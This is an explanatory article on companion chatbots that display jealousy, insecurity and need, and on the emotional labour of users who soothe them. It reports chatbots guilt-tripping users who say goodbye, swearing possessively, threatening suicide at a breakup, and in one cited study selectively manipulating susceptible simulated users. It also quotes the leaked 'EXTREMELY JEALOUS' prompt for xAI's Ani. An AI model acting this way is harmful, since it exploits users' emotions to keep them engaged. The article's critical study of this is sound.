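# Simulated jealousy and insecurity in AI companion chatbots, and the emotional labour of the users who respond

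## Companion chatbots, displayed emotion and emotional labour

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Some of these chatbots send messages that sound jealous, hurt or afraid of abandonment, and some users try to soothe the character that sent them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a study of 16 people who dated a chatbot when they were 18 to 25 years old, includes an account from a 20-year-old user of the Chinese app Maoxiang. She would wake up, say good morning and tell her companion that she loved him. He would ask whether she really did, or was only there because he met some need of hers. She would swear that she loved him, and keep swearing it as he repeated the question.

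Researchers have begun to study where this kind of pleading comes from, how often it happens, why people respond to needs they know are simulated, and how responding affects them. They rely mostly on interviews and forum posts, along with one large audit and a few experiments, so they know much more about what these exchanges are like than about how many people have them.

### The products and the people who use them

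Replika, launched by Luka, Inc. in 2017, is among the oldest apps that offer each user a single companion. The user customises a character and chooses whether it is a friend, a partner or a mentor. The app saves details from their chats and sometimes sends the first message. The company claims more than 42 million users worldwide but does not say how many still open the app.

Character.AI users pick from a large stock of characters that other users have written, or write their own by supplying a name, a personality and some guidelines for behaviour. The platform had 20 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, and Character.AI's chief executive said they chatted for an average of 80 minutes a day.

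Other people use a general assistant as a companion. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had done so, with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some people used Replika, a companion app, as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. Companions are hard to count because whether a chatbot is one depends on how people use it.

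The most careful figures come from the US. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, about half of whom used chatbots. Only 4% of adults used them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). These shares were 7% and 20% among adults under 30, compared with 1% and 2% among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). McClain, Anderson and colleagues asked teenagers aged 13 to 17 slightly different questions in autumn 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

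The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 27% of American adults who use the internet, because it counts anyone who has used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes. Only 31% of that group considered their chatbot a friend.

The wording of a question can change the answer considerably, even within a single group of users. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. When asked to pick one main reason for chatting, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. Pew's 4% is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a full count of people whose chatbot might one day write that it had missed them.

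Many users have a human partner, whom a chatbot simulating jealousy could present as a rival. The Wheatley Institute surveyed 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 for *Secret Soulmates*. Among those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly chatted with a simulated romantic partner.

### How a language model writes a character's lines

This sort of companion runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Each time the user sends a message, the app puts together one long document for the model to continue. The document usually opens with the system prompt, standing instructions from the company that the user seldom sees. The persona, a description of the character to play, comes next and can be short. On the app Chai, where users have made about five million characters, each character consists of a name, some text on its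 personality and an example conversation, according to Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for the developers who supply the models. The document also includes memories, which are facts the app has saved from earlier chats, such as the user's job or a friend's name. It ends with the recent conversation, stopping where the character is due to reply.

The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the document and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Everything in the document can shift those probabilities. Usually, the only information the model carries over from one reply to the next is what the app includes in the new document.

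A companion chatbot can display jealousy without being instructed to. Suppose its persona is a devoted boyfriend who has lost people before, its saved memories mention a friend called Tom, and the user types that she is going out with Tom tonight. In the novels, scripts and forum posts used to train the model, men like this often respond to such news by sulking or asking an anxious question, so the model is more likely to produce a sulky reply than it would be if the persona were a cheerful flatmate. xAI, however, did call for extreme jealousy in its system prompt for Ani, the anime companion in its Grok app.

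*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part. In this account, the model never commits to one character in advance. Many characters fit the text so far, and each new word narrows the range. A companion can therefore drift towards insecurity without anyone having chosen it. The user's replies become part of the text too. After a few rounds of doubt and comfort, the text reads as a story about an insecure lover, and more doubt is a natural way for it to continue. This may be part of why the woman on Maoxiang could not settle the question by answering it.

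Companies rarely release the raw text predictor. They train it further on dialogues and reinforce the kinds of answers they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this later training refines a character the model can already play, and that users of an ordinary assistant are still mostly talking to a character. They cite emotional language as evidence. Anthropic's Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful material and joy at solving a hard debugging problem, and the researchers know of nothing in Claude's training that would directly encourage either. They attribute this to the model predicting what a human in that position would express. They are unsure how complete this picture of AI assistants is.

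### Why a jealous message is not evidence of jealousy

Companions make many first-person claims that nobody would take at face value. The woman on Maoxiang sent her companion a photograph from a trip, and it recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby. When she asked how it knew the place, it replied that it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She found the restaurant, but she knew that there had been no business trip and that the story came from the persona. A declaration of jealousy from the same character comes from the same process as this story.

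A statement is evidence of a feeling if it is more likely to appear when the feeling exists than when it does not. Human professions of jealousy usually pass this test, though imperfectly, because people also fake and hide what they feel. A language model's professions do not pass it, because a jealous line is the probable continuation of a certain kind of text whether or not anything is felt. It still makes sense to call the character a chatbot plays jealous. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of Marks and colleagues' argument, compares this to discussing Hamlet's psychology without supposing that he exists. Whether a machine could feel anything is a separate question, and a chatbot's claims about its feelings are not evidence either way.

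### Jealousy, insecurity and need

The terms for this behaviour include the word "simulated" because they describe only what appears on the screen, not whether the chatbot feels anything. *Simulated jealousy* is text or speech in which a chatbot objects to the user's other relationships or claims the user for itself. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots. One of them had asked her companion about kissing a male friend, and it replied, "No, you are already mine."

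*Simulated insecurity* is text or speech in which a chatbot expresses doubt about the user's love or fear of neglect, replacement or abandonment. For example, one user's companion complained that her enthusiasms were short-lived and wrote, "How long will you maintain interest in me". It suggested one year, two years, or until she found a more advanced AI.

Displayed jealousy and insecurity often occur together. A third participant reported that whenever she talked about going out with close female friends, her companion went quiet and then said, "I hope you don't forget about me when you're having fun with others," which could count as either. The broader term *displayed need* covers both, along with any other statement by a chatbot that it requires the user's attention, love or care. For example, a reviewer on Replika's App Store page had a companion that mentioned boredom and loneliness,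 with no reference to a rival or doubt about being loved. The reviewer, who was sometimes too busy to say hello, asked the company to allow a second AI on the account so that the first would have someone to talk to.

*Reassurance* is whatever a user says or does to calm displayed jealousy or insecurity. Swearing that one loves the companion is the plainest form.

### Emotional labour and emotion work

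Pang and colleagues write that simulated jealousy, anger and insecurity shift "the burden of emotional labor" back onto the user. The term "emotional labor" comes from the American sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who used it more narrowly. In *The Managed Heart* (1983) she studied flight attendants at Delta Air Lines, which wanted them to smile in a way passengers would believe. Hochschild called merely putting on the expression surface acting. Instructors taught what she called deep acting, in which a trainee pictured the cabin as her own living room and the passengers as her guests, or thought of an abusive passenger as a frightened child, until she felt something like the warmth she had to show.

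Hochschild used the term *emotional labour* for managing one's own feelings, in return for a wage, to produce a display that puts somebody else in the right state of mind. The employer trains the worker to do this, sets rules for it and supervises the result. People also manage their feelings in private, as when they work up some enthusiasm for a friend's news or hold down their irritation with a parent. Hochschild called this unpaid version *emotion work*, though the inner effort may be identical.

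By that test, the woman on Maoxiang was doing emotion work, because nobody paid her and she was talking to someone she regarded as her partner. But the term fits awkwardly, because the makers of a companion app often earn more when people stay, whereas no company gains from how long a wife spends reassuring her husband. The customer is also soothing the product, whereas in Hochschild's airline cabin the employee soothed the customer. Writers on chatbots mostly use "emotional labour" loosely, for any effort put into maintaining the relationship, and it is disputed whether "labour" is the right word.

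### Undemanding company that makes demands

Jealousy and insecurity are at odds with how Replika advertises its product, which it says is for anyone who wants a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". Many users say this is the appeal. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied liked their chatbots' constant availability and what the researchers call "inexhaustible tolerance". In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults who had dated chatbots said that these relationships took very little effort.

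*Replika*, a guide for families on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that a Replika will only ever agree with its user, which is poor preparation for dealing with real people. Yet the guide also relays users' reports of companions that made them feel guilty enough to keep talking and, in extreme cases, turned hostile and possessive at the mention of spending less time together.

Both descriptions could be true of the same relationship, because they concern different kinds of effort. One participant in Pang and colleagues' study said that with a human partner she had to keep up an image of someone positive who loved life, but with her AI she could be lazy and full of faults. Users who are relieved of the worry of being judged can still put a great deal of effort into looking after their companion.

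Oddly, people look after their chatbots even though they have many ways to avoid doing so. A user can close the app and, on many services, rewrite the persona or discard a reply and generate another. One participant did this on a role-play platform, and compared herself to a director with absolute control over the set. But the woman whose companion said it hoped she would not forget it felt guilty about her evenings with friends, as if she were betraying someone.

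## Where jealous and insecure behaviour comes from

A companion chatbot can act jealous because the company instructed it to, someone wrote jealousy into its character, training favoured such replies, or the conversation moved in that direction. Several of these causes can contribute to a single message, and the user sees only the message. Outsiders know much more about the instructions than about the training, because they have read some prompts and personas but have seen very little of the companies' training data or internal tests.

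### What xAI asked for

The clearest case of a company telling a chatbot to act jealous is Ani, the anime girlfriend that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in its Grok app on 14 July 2025. That day, an X user called @techdevnotes posted what they claimed were Ani's instructions (Know Your Meme, *Grok Ani AI Companion*). Grok's website later exposed the prompts for many of its personas, including Ani (404 Media, *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*).

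*Grok Companion Extracted Params*, posted on GitHub by cyoungberg, contains the prompt and the app's settings for the character. Most of the prompt describes someone easy-going. Ani grew up in a small town with a dog called Dominus, prefers quiet nights to parties, and talks as if she and the user had just met. A later section, under a heading that warns the model not to mention its contents unless asked, includes the line "You are the user's CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend". It describes the relationship as "codepedent" and has Ani expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It also includes "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS. If you feel jealous you shout explitives!!!" (the misspellings are in the original). Near the end, the prompt tells the model to act on feelings without saying them out loud, so a model that followed it would make a scene instead of remarking that it felt jealous.

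This wording comes from unofficial copies, but there are good reasons to trust them. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted parts of the text as xAI's during launch week. A second copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, has the same lines about jealousy. cyoungberg's file has a blank for Ani's current tone of voice. In the second copy, the blank is filled with a sentence that matches one of the tones listed elsewhere in cyoungberg's file, which suggests that somebody captured the second copy from the running app.

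cyoungberg's file also describes an affection score, which the settings call a romance meter. The app gives the conversation to a model with separate instructions to judge the user's approach and add or subtract points. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the scoring rules change as the relationship advances.

| What the user does | Neutral stage | Interested stage | Intimate stage |
|---|---|---|---|
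| Greets Ani | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is kind, creative or curious about Ani | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Opens up about hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Offers a sexual compliment or topic | no rule | no rule | +5 to +10 |
| Is rude (at the intimate stage, "an asshole") | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |
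| Is inappropriate for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | no rule |

The score affects how Ani talks. Between 0 and 5 points, the model is instructed to sound a bit sad and downhearted. From 61 to 75 it should expect better compliments and sometimes more attention, and from 76 it is open to sexual topics. The settings also unlock a change of outfit at level 3, after 200 experience points. Those points are probably counted separately, since the affection score stops at 100. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a profile of the character from August 2025, puts the lingerie at level 5.

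None of the scoring rules mentions jealousy or deducts points for neglecting Ani or seeing other people. But calming a jealous Ani would usually raise the user's score. A new user who answers a burst of swearing from Ani with "you're the only girl I think about" would earn 5 to 10 points for a light romantic comment, if it sounds sincere, while one who swears back would lose 3 to 8. This is an inference from the written rules, not a finding about real users' scores.

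At least one user's experience closely fits the prompt. For the New York Times article *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Conger interviewed a man called Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. He told Ani that he was married and did not want their future conversations to be intimate. "She just went berserk on me," he said. Ani swore at him and expressed jealousy, and when he reminded it that it was an AI companion, it reacted as if he had said "the most insulting thing possible". Jealousy alone could have had almost any source, but jealousy with swearing matches the prompt's specific instructions. xAI did not respond when Conger asked about the chatbots and their safeguards.

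xAI still offered the character in early 2026, when the newsletter Big Technology listed it among the features built to attract Grok's mostly male users. A reviewer's blog, in *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), describes an Android release, new characters and adjustments to the affection system. It is unclear whether the lines about jealousy survive. The August 2025 profile called Ani "Subtly Overly Possessive" and gave her a secret wish for a codependent relationship, which may reflect a milder prompt. It may equally be the writer's paraphrase, and the same profile also says that Ani can be extremely jealous.

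### What one line can change

To see how an instruction like xAI's works, suppose a companion's persona describes an affectionate girlfriend, and the user types, "I'm going out with friends tonight." The companion replies, "Have fun! Tell me everything when you get home."

Now the developer adds one line to the persona, "She gets jealous easily", and sends the same message to the same model. The reply is, "Which friends? You didn't mention this yesterday." Nobody wrote that reply, but the new line made "Which" a more probable first word and "Have" a less probable one, and a cheerful ending would read oddly after "Which friends?"

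The software picks each word partly by chance, so the developer generates 100 replies from each version rather than relying on one. With the line, 70 replies are jealous, and 4 are still jealous without it, because a loving girlfriend in a story sometimes minds being left at home. These numbers are invented too.

### Characters that users write

Users can also write jealousy into a companion's personality themselves. One woman whom Pang and colleagues interviewed modelled her companion on the boyfriend she had just left. She described him as introverted, but said that he "gets jealous easily and has a strong desire to control", and that he sometimes swore and became violent. She was reluctant to give a chatbot this personality, but tried it after seeing friends on social media claim that an AI "can be tamed". She missed her ex, and later told the companion things she had never got to say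 to him.

Her account documents where the traits came from, but it is weaker evidence of their effect. She quoted one companion as saying "I will always be yours, and you will always be mine", which would suit a controlling boyfriend but also nearly any romantic lead. Another participant's experience is a clearer test of whether a companion follows its written persona. She modelled a companion on a man who had rejected her, and wrote in its prompt that he did not like her. When she asked whether she could be his girlfriend, the companion refused. She knew it refused because of what she had written, but she still felt that she was "being rejected again".

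These two women knew what was in their prompts, but many people start with a character that somebody else wrote. Pang and colleagues recruited from rednote, a Chinese social media platform where people in relationships with chatbots exchange prompt guides and compare persona settings. Seven of the 30 participants shared advice, conversation excerpts or experiences of their own. Someone who only wanted an intense boyfriend can therefore end up using a description that another person wrote to work through a break-up.

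The character's description shapes every reply, so a phrase like "gets jealous easily" affects the conversation even if the user has never read it. An example conversation in which the character sulks over a missed call can have the same effect without using the word "jealous". Someone who picks the character for its picture and opening line may think the sulking is a quirk of the AI or that the company planned it. How often this happens is unknown. Pang and colleagues found in interviews that people write such traits and trade personas, but the researchers did not trace any single description from its author to a stranger.

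Users can also bring out insecurity through the way they chat, even when the companion's description doesn't mention it. One of Pang and colleagues' participants said that she often bullied her companion and scolded it over trivial matters, which made it doubt itself and wonder what it had said wrong. She enjoyed its constant apologies, though anyone who read only the companion's messages would see a very insecure chatbot and not her part in it.

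### The script in the training data

Jealous and insecure lines also appear when no companion company wrote the character. In Pang and colleagues' study, the companion that asked how long its user would stay interested ran on ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. The user whose companion told her "you are already mine" used ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Both women may have given their companions a persona, but the models must already have learned how a jealous or abandoned lover talks.

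The obvious source is the fiction and online role-play in the chatbots' training data, which is an unrepresentative sample of how lovers behave. Romance writers use a rival or a threatened departure to make a reserved character show strong feeling. Contented partners create little drama, so they are probably rarer in stories than in life.

That explanation is plausible but hard to check. Developers rarely publish their full training data, and even with that data, nobody could trace a particular sulky message to a particular novel. It also explains only why the model can write such a scene. How often it does so depends on the prompt and on what the company rewards in later training.

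### Rewarding the replies that keep people talking

In that later training, companies adjust the model to produce replies that score well on some measure, often human preference. People choose the better of two replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. A company can also use its customers' behaviour as the measure.

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, described an early version of this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). Irvine and colleagues used signals from users' behaviour in the app to label replies automatically, then trained a reward model on the labels. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the software discarded those the reward model scored low. In trials on groups of 10,000 new daily users, average conversation length rose by up to 70%. The researchers linked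 the longer conversations to an increase of more than 30% in retention, the share of users who come back.

The researchers were not studying jealousy, and their results do not show that the method produced any, but it could. A user is more likely to answer "Are you leaving because of something I said?" than "Sleep well." A reward model trained on many such moments might score the question higher, and the company would then get an insecure chatbot without anyone there having thought about insecurity.

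Training could also discourage this behaviour. Carlos deleted his chat history the same summer that Ani swore at him, and a system trained to keep users over several months might learn to avoid such outbursts. The behaviour that training reinforces depends on what the company measures and over what period.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the general worry in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If real companion chatbots learned to cling in this way, a company that tested its chatbot on typical customers could miss it. But the experiments involved no real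 users, and they measured manipulation in general rather than displays of jealousy.

### When the user's own feelings come back

One of Pang and colleagues' participants described a language model as a mirror. She said that "your attachment style, the projections you place upon them" and your emotional traumas may come back to you amplified. On this view, a user's insecurity would lead the companion to act insecure.

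Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) provide the most evidence on this in *Illusions of Intimacy*. They gathered over 30,000 screenshots of companion chats posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, used one AI model to read the text, and used another to score each message for eight emotions. The emotions in the chatbots' replies tended to follow those in the users' messages. For each extra point of joy in a user's message, the reply contained about a third of a point more. The increase was about a sixth of a point for sadness, a ninth for anger and less than a tenth for fear.

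The researchers also looked at the first message in each chat in which a user showed a strong emotion. For all eight emotions, the chatbots' replies to these messages scored above the chatbots' average. Chu and colleagues describe this as amplifying the user's feelings, but that claims too much, because a reply can be angrier than a chatbot's average and still be much calmer than the message it answers. Over whole conversations, the chatbots expressed less anger and more joy than the users did.

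The study did not measure insecurity. Fear is probably the closest emotion it did measure, and the chatbots echoed it only faintly. The study therefore supports the mirror theory much better for affection than for anxiety. The screenshots are also limited evidence because people post their strangest exchanges, and the typical screenshot held only five turns, whereas a user's insecurity might take months to change how a companion behaves.

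Chu and colleagues call emotional entanglement an "inevitable byproduct" of tuning models on human preferences. But they did not compare tuned models with untuned ones, so their data cannot separate the effect of tuning from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue in the tone of the preceding text. That tendency alone would produce some mirroring.

Mirroring also cannot fully explain how users influence a companion's behaviour. The woman who scolded her companion was domineering, but it became apologetic. A model continues the scene it is given, and in many scenes the second character would feel something different from the first.

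### Features that leave room for need, and the money behind them

Some features of companion apps make chatbots more likely to act needy, even though the features don't explicitly call for it. When an app sends the first message, it has no user message to respond to, and the user's absence is an obvious subject. xAI wrote a greeting for users returning to Ani that calls the user "just the person I was hoping to see". Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* reports a needier version, which Ani said after the reviewer had left the app for a while: "Time moves so slowly when you're not here." The reviewer did not report any jealousy, and does not seem to have given Ani a rival to be jealous of.

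Saved memories provide the rivals a chatbot acts jealous of, and can keep a quarrel going from one week to the next. When Carlos deleted his chat history, he also deleted Ani's record of his marriage. Message limits don't make a model jealous, but arguing uses up the user's allowance, which gives the company a possible reason not to reduce the arguments.

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, attribute features like these to how the companies earn money. They describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a company that promises to relieve loneliness can profit by prolonging it. Many companion apps are free to start and charge for extras such as romantic content. Muldoon and Parke argue that this encourages "emotional upselling loops", in which the company deepens a user's attachment to sell more. In one of their examples, companions sent unrequested voice messages with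 a note about how intimate it felt to send one, and users had to pay to listen. They also cite roughly 800 reports in Google Play reviews of Replika that characters introduced unwanted sexual content and ignored requests to stop.

Their article is theoretical. It draws on marketing, other people's studies and the economics of the business, and it contains no test of whether jealous companions earn more. Muldoon and Parke mostly describe companions as too agreeable. They write of products that flatter, remove friction and offer care "without demanding reciprocity", which describes Ani poorly. If their argument were extended to say that jealousy also keeps people attached, the same incentive would explain both undemanding and jealous companions, so it could not predict which a company would build.

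Muldoon and Parke quote an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use, mainly from subscriptions, or about $1.20 a month from someone who chats for 80 minutes a day. A subscriber who pays a flat fee brings in nothing extra by staying up late to calm a jealous chatbot, and the company has to pay for the computing. The company gains if the experience makes the subscriber more likely to renew, and loses if it leads them to cancel. Advertising would change this, because each additional hour could carry more adverts. Ark Invest thought that advertising could raise earnings per hour fivefold.

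### Reading intent from what a chatbot writes

People who receive a jealous message often want to know whether somebody intended it. The message alone is weak evidence that somebody did. Suppose one companion in 50 has a line in its prompt asking for jealousy and, as in the earlier invented example, 70 in 100 replies are jealous with the line and 4 in 100 without it. If 5,000 companions each hear about a night out, the 100 with the line produce about 70 jealous replies, and the other 4,900 produce about 196. Only around a quarter of the jealous replies come from companions told to be jealous, even though the instruction makes jealousy far more likely. Nobody knows the real numbers, and different ones would change this fraction.

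Somebody at xAI wrote Ani's jealousy into her prompt in capital letters, but the prompt does not include a reason. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for safer products, told Conger that AI companies "know that emotional attachment means more engagement and more market share". That may well be the reason. But internet users also noticed that Ani looks a lot like Misa Amane, a character from the anime *Death Note* who is obsessively in love with its main character, and the possessive girlfriend is a familiar anime type. A writer could have made Ani jealous because fans of the genre enjoy it, or for both reasons.

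When a companion's prompt is secret, a pattern across many conversations is more informative than any one message. If the companions on one app often became needy just as users were leaving, which the farewell audit in the next section examines, chance would be a poor explanation, but the company might still have trained the behaviour in without noticing. Outsiders could narrow down the cause by running the same persona on several apps, or by removing a suspect line from the prompt if they have it. Only the company can compare versions of its own model on its own customers, and a record of such a comparison would be the best evidence of intent. If staff saw that a clingy version kept users longer and released it for that reason, they chose the behaviour, even if nobody had originally asked for it.

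## What companion chatbots say, and how often

Users who describe a jealous or insecure companion can usually say what set it off, often something they had just typed. This makes such behaviour hard to count, because researchers will miss replies triggered by messages they never send, such as a mention of a boyfriend.

### What sets off each kind of display

Jealousy usually follows the mention of another person. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her Character.AI companion about her boyfriend, it asked, "why do you have another man?" Sometimes the rival is only hypothetical, as when another participant's companion told her to change her dress before a party because the dress would attract attention.

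Chatbots can accuse users even when no rival is involved. A chatbot may answer a plain goodbye with "You're just going to leave?", and when the woman on Maoxiang told her companion that she loved him, he suggested that she was using him.

Companion chatbots can express fear of abandonment after almost any sign that the user has a life elsewhere. When a student said he was tired of studying, his chatbot replied that it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once he was busy or happier. Chatbots often express self-doubt after criticism, as happened with the user who scolded her companion over trifles. They can also express anger after a refusal, as Ani did when Carlos said he did not want intimate conversations.

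The most extreme messages come at a breakup. One woman tried to leave her companion because she could no longer stand its possessiveness, and it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." Another user had created the character and based it on a man in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from that persona.

Nobody has counted all these displays in a representative sample of conversations. The best count covers a single trigger, the goodbye.

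### Whether people say goodbye to a chatbot

Before testing how apps respond to a goodbye, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, checked how often people say one. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 parting expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008; in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing; and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness, in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day.

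Together, these make up 12.8% of conversations. The figure of "nearly a quarter" in the paper's closing discussion is true only of Cleverbot.

Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. But they searched each conversation from start to finish, so part of the increase may be because longer conversations have more places for a word like "bye" to appear.

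### The farewell audit

De Freitas and colleagues then audited six apps from the Google Play Store: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. The researchers told it to chat as a human would, opening with a casual remark or question and following up on the companion's replies. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the companion's reply. They did this 200 times on each app.

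The researchers started every conversation with no history from earlier ones. On Replika, they created a new profile each time. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked at random from the popular characters on the screen.

Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies, drew up six categories of what they call emotional manipulation, and sorted the replies independently. They agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.91 to 1 on each app, where 1 is complete agreement. This shows that the categories are easy to apply, but it doesn't show that "manipulation" is the right word for everything in them.

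At least one tactic appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies (118 of 200), 57% of Talkie's (114), 31% of Replika's (62), 26.5% of Character.AI's (53), 13.5% of Chai's (27) and none of Flourish's.

With 200 replies from each app, chance could easily explain the gap between PolyBuzz and Talkie or between Replika and Character.AI, but not the one between Character.AI and Chai. On apps where users write the characters, the rate also depends partly on which characters were popular that week.

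Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. De Freitas and colleagues take its result as evidence that manipulative goodbyes are avoidable, which seems right. They also write that some platforms "actively exploit" the moment of farewell, but later leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' prompts, optimisation or some unplanned effect of training.

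### What the 37% means

De Freitas and colleagues report that an average of 37.4% of replies to farewells were manipulative, or 374 of 1,000 across five apps. This excludes a sixth app, Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%, or 374 of 1,200. The abstract applies the 37% to "1,200 real farewells", although the figure covers only 1,000 and a language model played the user. De Freitas (2026) used the safer phrase "over one-third" to describe the finding for a Harvard webinar.

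An earlier version of the abstract gave 43%. The later paper does not explain the change, and the phrase "nearly half" remains in its discussion, which fits the earlier figure better. Leaving out Chai as well as Flourish gives 347 replies out of 800, or 43.4%, so the earlier figure may have been an average of four apps, though this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

The paper gives each tactic as a share of the 374 manipulative replies. Converting the shares into counts shows how often each tactic appeared in all 1,000 replies from the five apps.

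| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Wait, what?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | "I want to say one more thing." | 58 |
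| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes the user as unable to leave | "No, you're not going." | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | — | 12 |

The counts add up to 401 because some replies used more than one tactic.

Emotional neglect is the closest of the six types of manipulative reply to simulated insecurity. It made up 21.12% of these replies, or about 79 in every 1,000 replies overall. Some of the restraint replies also sound possessive, and counting all 50 would raise the total to at most 129 in 1,000. "I want to say one more thing" arouses curiosity but does not display a need.

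Premature exit is the largest category partly because of how the test was designed. GPT-4o, playing the user, asked friendly questions and then abruptly left after four exchanges. A polite host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest who did that. A pleading reply like "I exist solely for you" is much odder from a character the user has only just met, so the 79 pleading replies are probably better evidence of displayed need than the 374.

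These percentages are also shares of goodbyes, so the rates per conversation are lower. If one conversation in eight contains a goodbye, about one conversation in 21 would include a manipulative reply to it, and about one in 100 an emotional-neglect reply. This estimate is rough because the data on goodbyes and the data on replies come from different sets of apps. At the audit's rate, someone who says goodnight to a companion every evening would get an emotional-neglect reply two or three times a month, if long-used companions behave like new ones.

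### What happens after the fourth exchange

There is good reason to doubt that the audit measures jealousy. A new companion has no saved memories of a boyfriend or a quarrel. The prepared goodbyes mentioned no one it could be jealous of, and none of the six tactics involves a rival. An app could therefore score zero and still produce jealous messages whenever a user mentioned a date.

The audit also stopped at the first reply, so it cannot show whether a chatbot would drop the subject or keep asking, as the companion on Maoxiang did. It would also miss messages that companions send while their users are away. When the participant with the boyfriend went to visit him, her companion sent notifications to her phone, one of which read, "I could be better."

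Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, included user absences in their study of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, then reopened it and sent a message. Because they were studying the apps' interfaces, they counted things like misleading claims and confusing menus and did not classify what the characters wrote.

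Jealousy and insecurity do not necessarily grow with time. After months of use, a companion's saved chats might include the user coming back every evening, which makes the chatbot more likely to say goodnight calmly. Users may also leave companions they find tiresome, so the relationships that last may be the less troublesome ones.

### Four weeks with one Replika

In a study published in *Social Media + Society*, Jocher and Verwiebe followed one simulated romance between a researcher and a Replika from beginning to end. The researcher chatted with the Replika every day for four weeks. Jocher and Verwiebe divided the relationship into build-up, continuation, decline and ending, following a model that the psychologist George Levinger developed for human couples, and coded the emotions that Replika expressed.

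In Jocher and Verwiebe's study, the emotions Replika expressed included love or affection, happiness, contentment and joy, but also disappointment, anger, jealousy and fear. The negative emotions increased especially during crises. When the researcher ended the relationship, Replika said it accepted the breakup but kept trying to maintain the emotional bond. Jocher and Verwiebe conclude that it disregarded the user's emotional boundaries.

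A four-exchange test could not have detected this, because the assurance looks inconsistent only when read alongside the later messages. Someone who checked only the reply to "I'm breaking up with you" would have rated it good.

But the study involved one researcher and one companion, and the researcher wrote half of the conversation. Someone acting out the decline of a relationship will type things that make hurt or angry replies more likely, and the study had no second researcher who behaved differently for comparison. It shows that Replika can express jealousy and fear within a month and can keep pursuing a user after a breakup, but not how often this happens with other users.

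Conflict is not rare among people who date chatbots. Of the 16 young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, 13 had conflicts with their companions and seven broke up with them, though five of those seven later went back. A major source of conflict was companions forgetting the relationship's history, which users then had to explain again, so the companions' neediness was not always the cause.

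### What Replika users post

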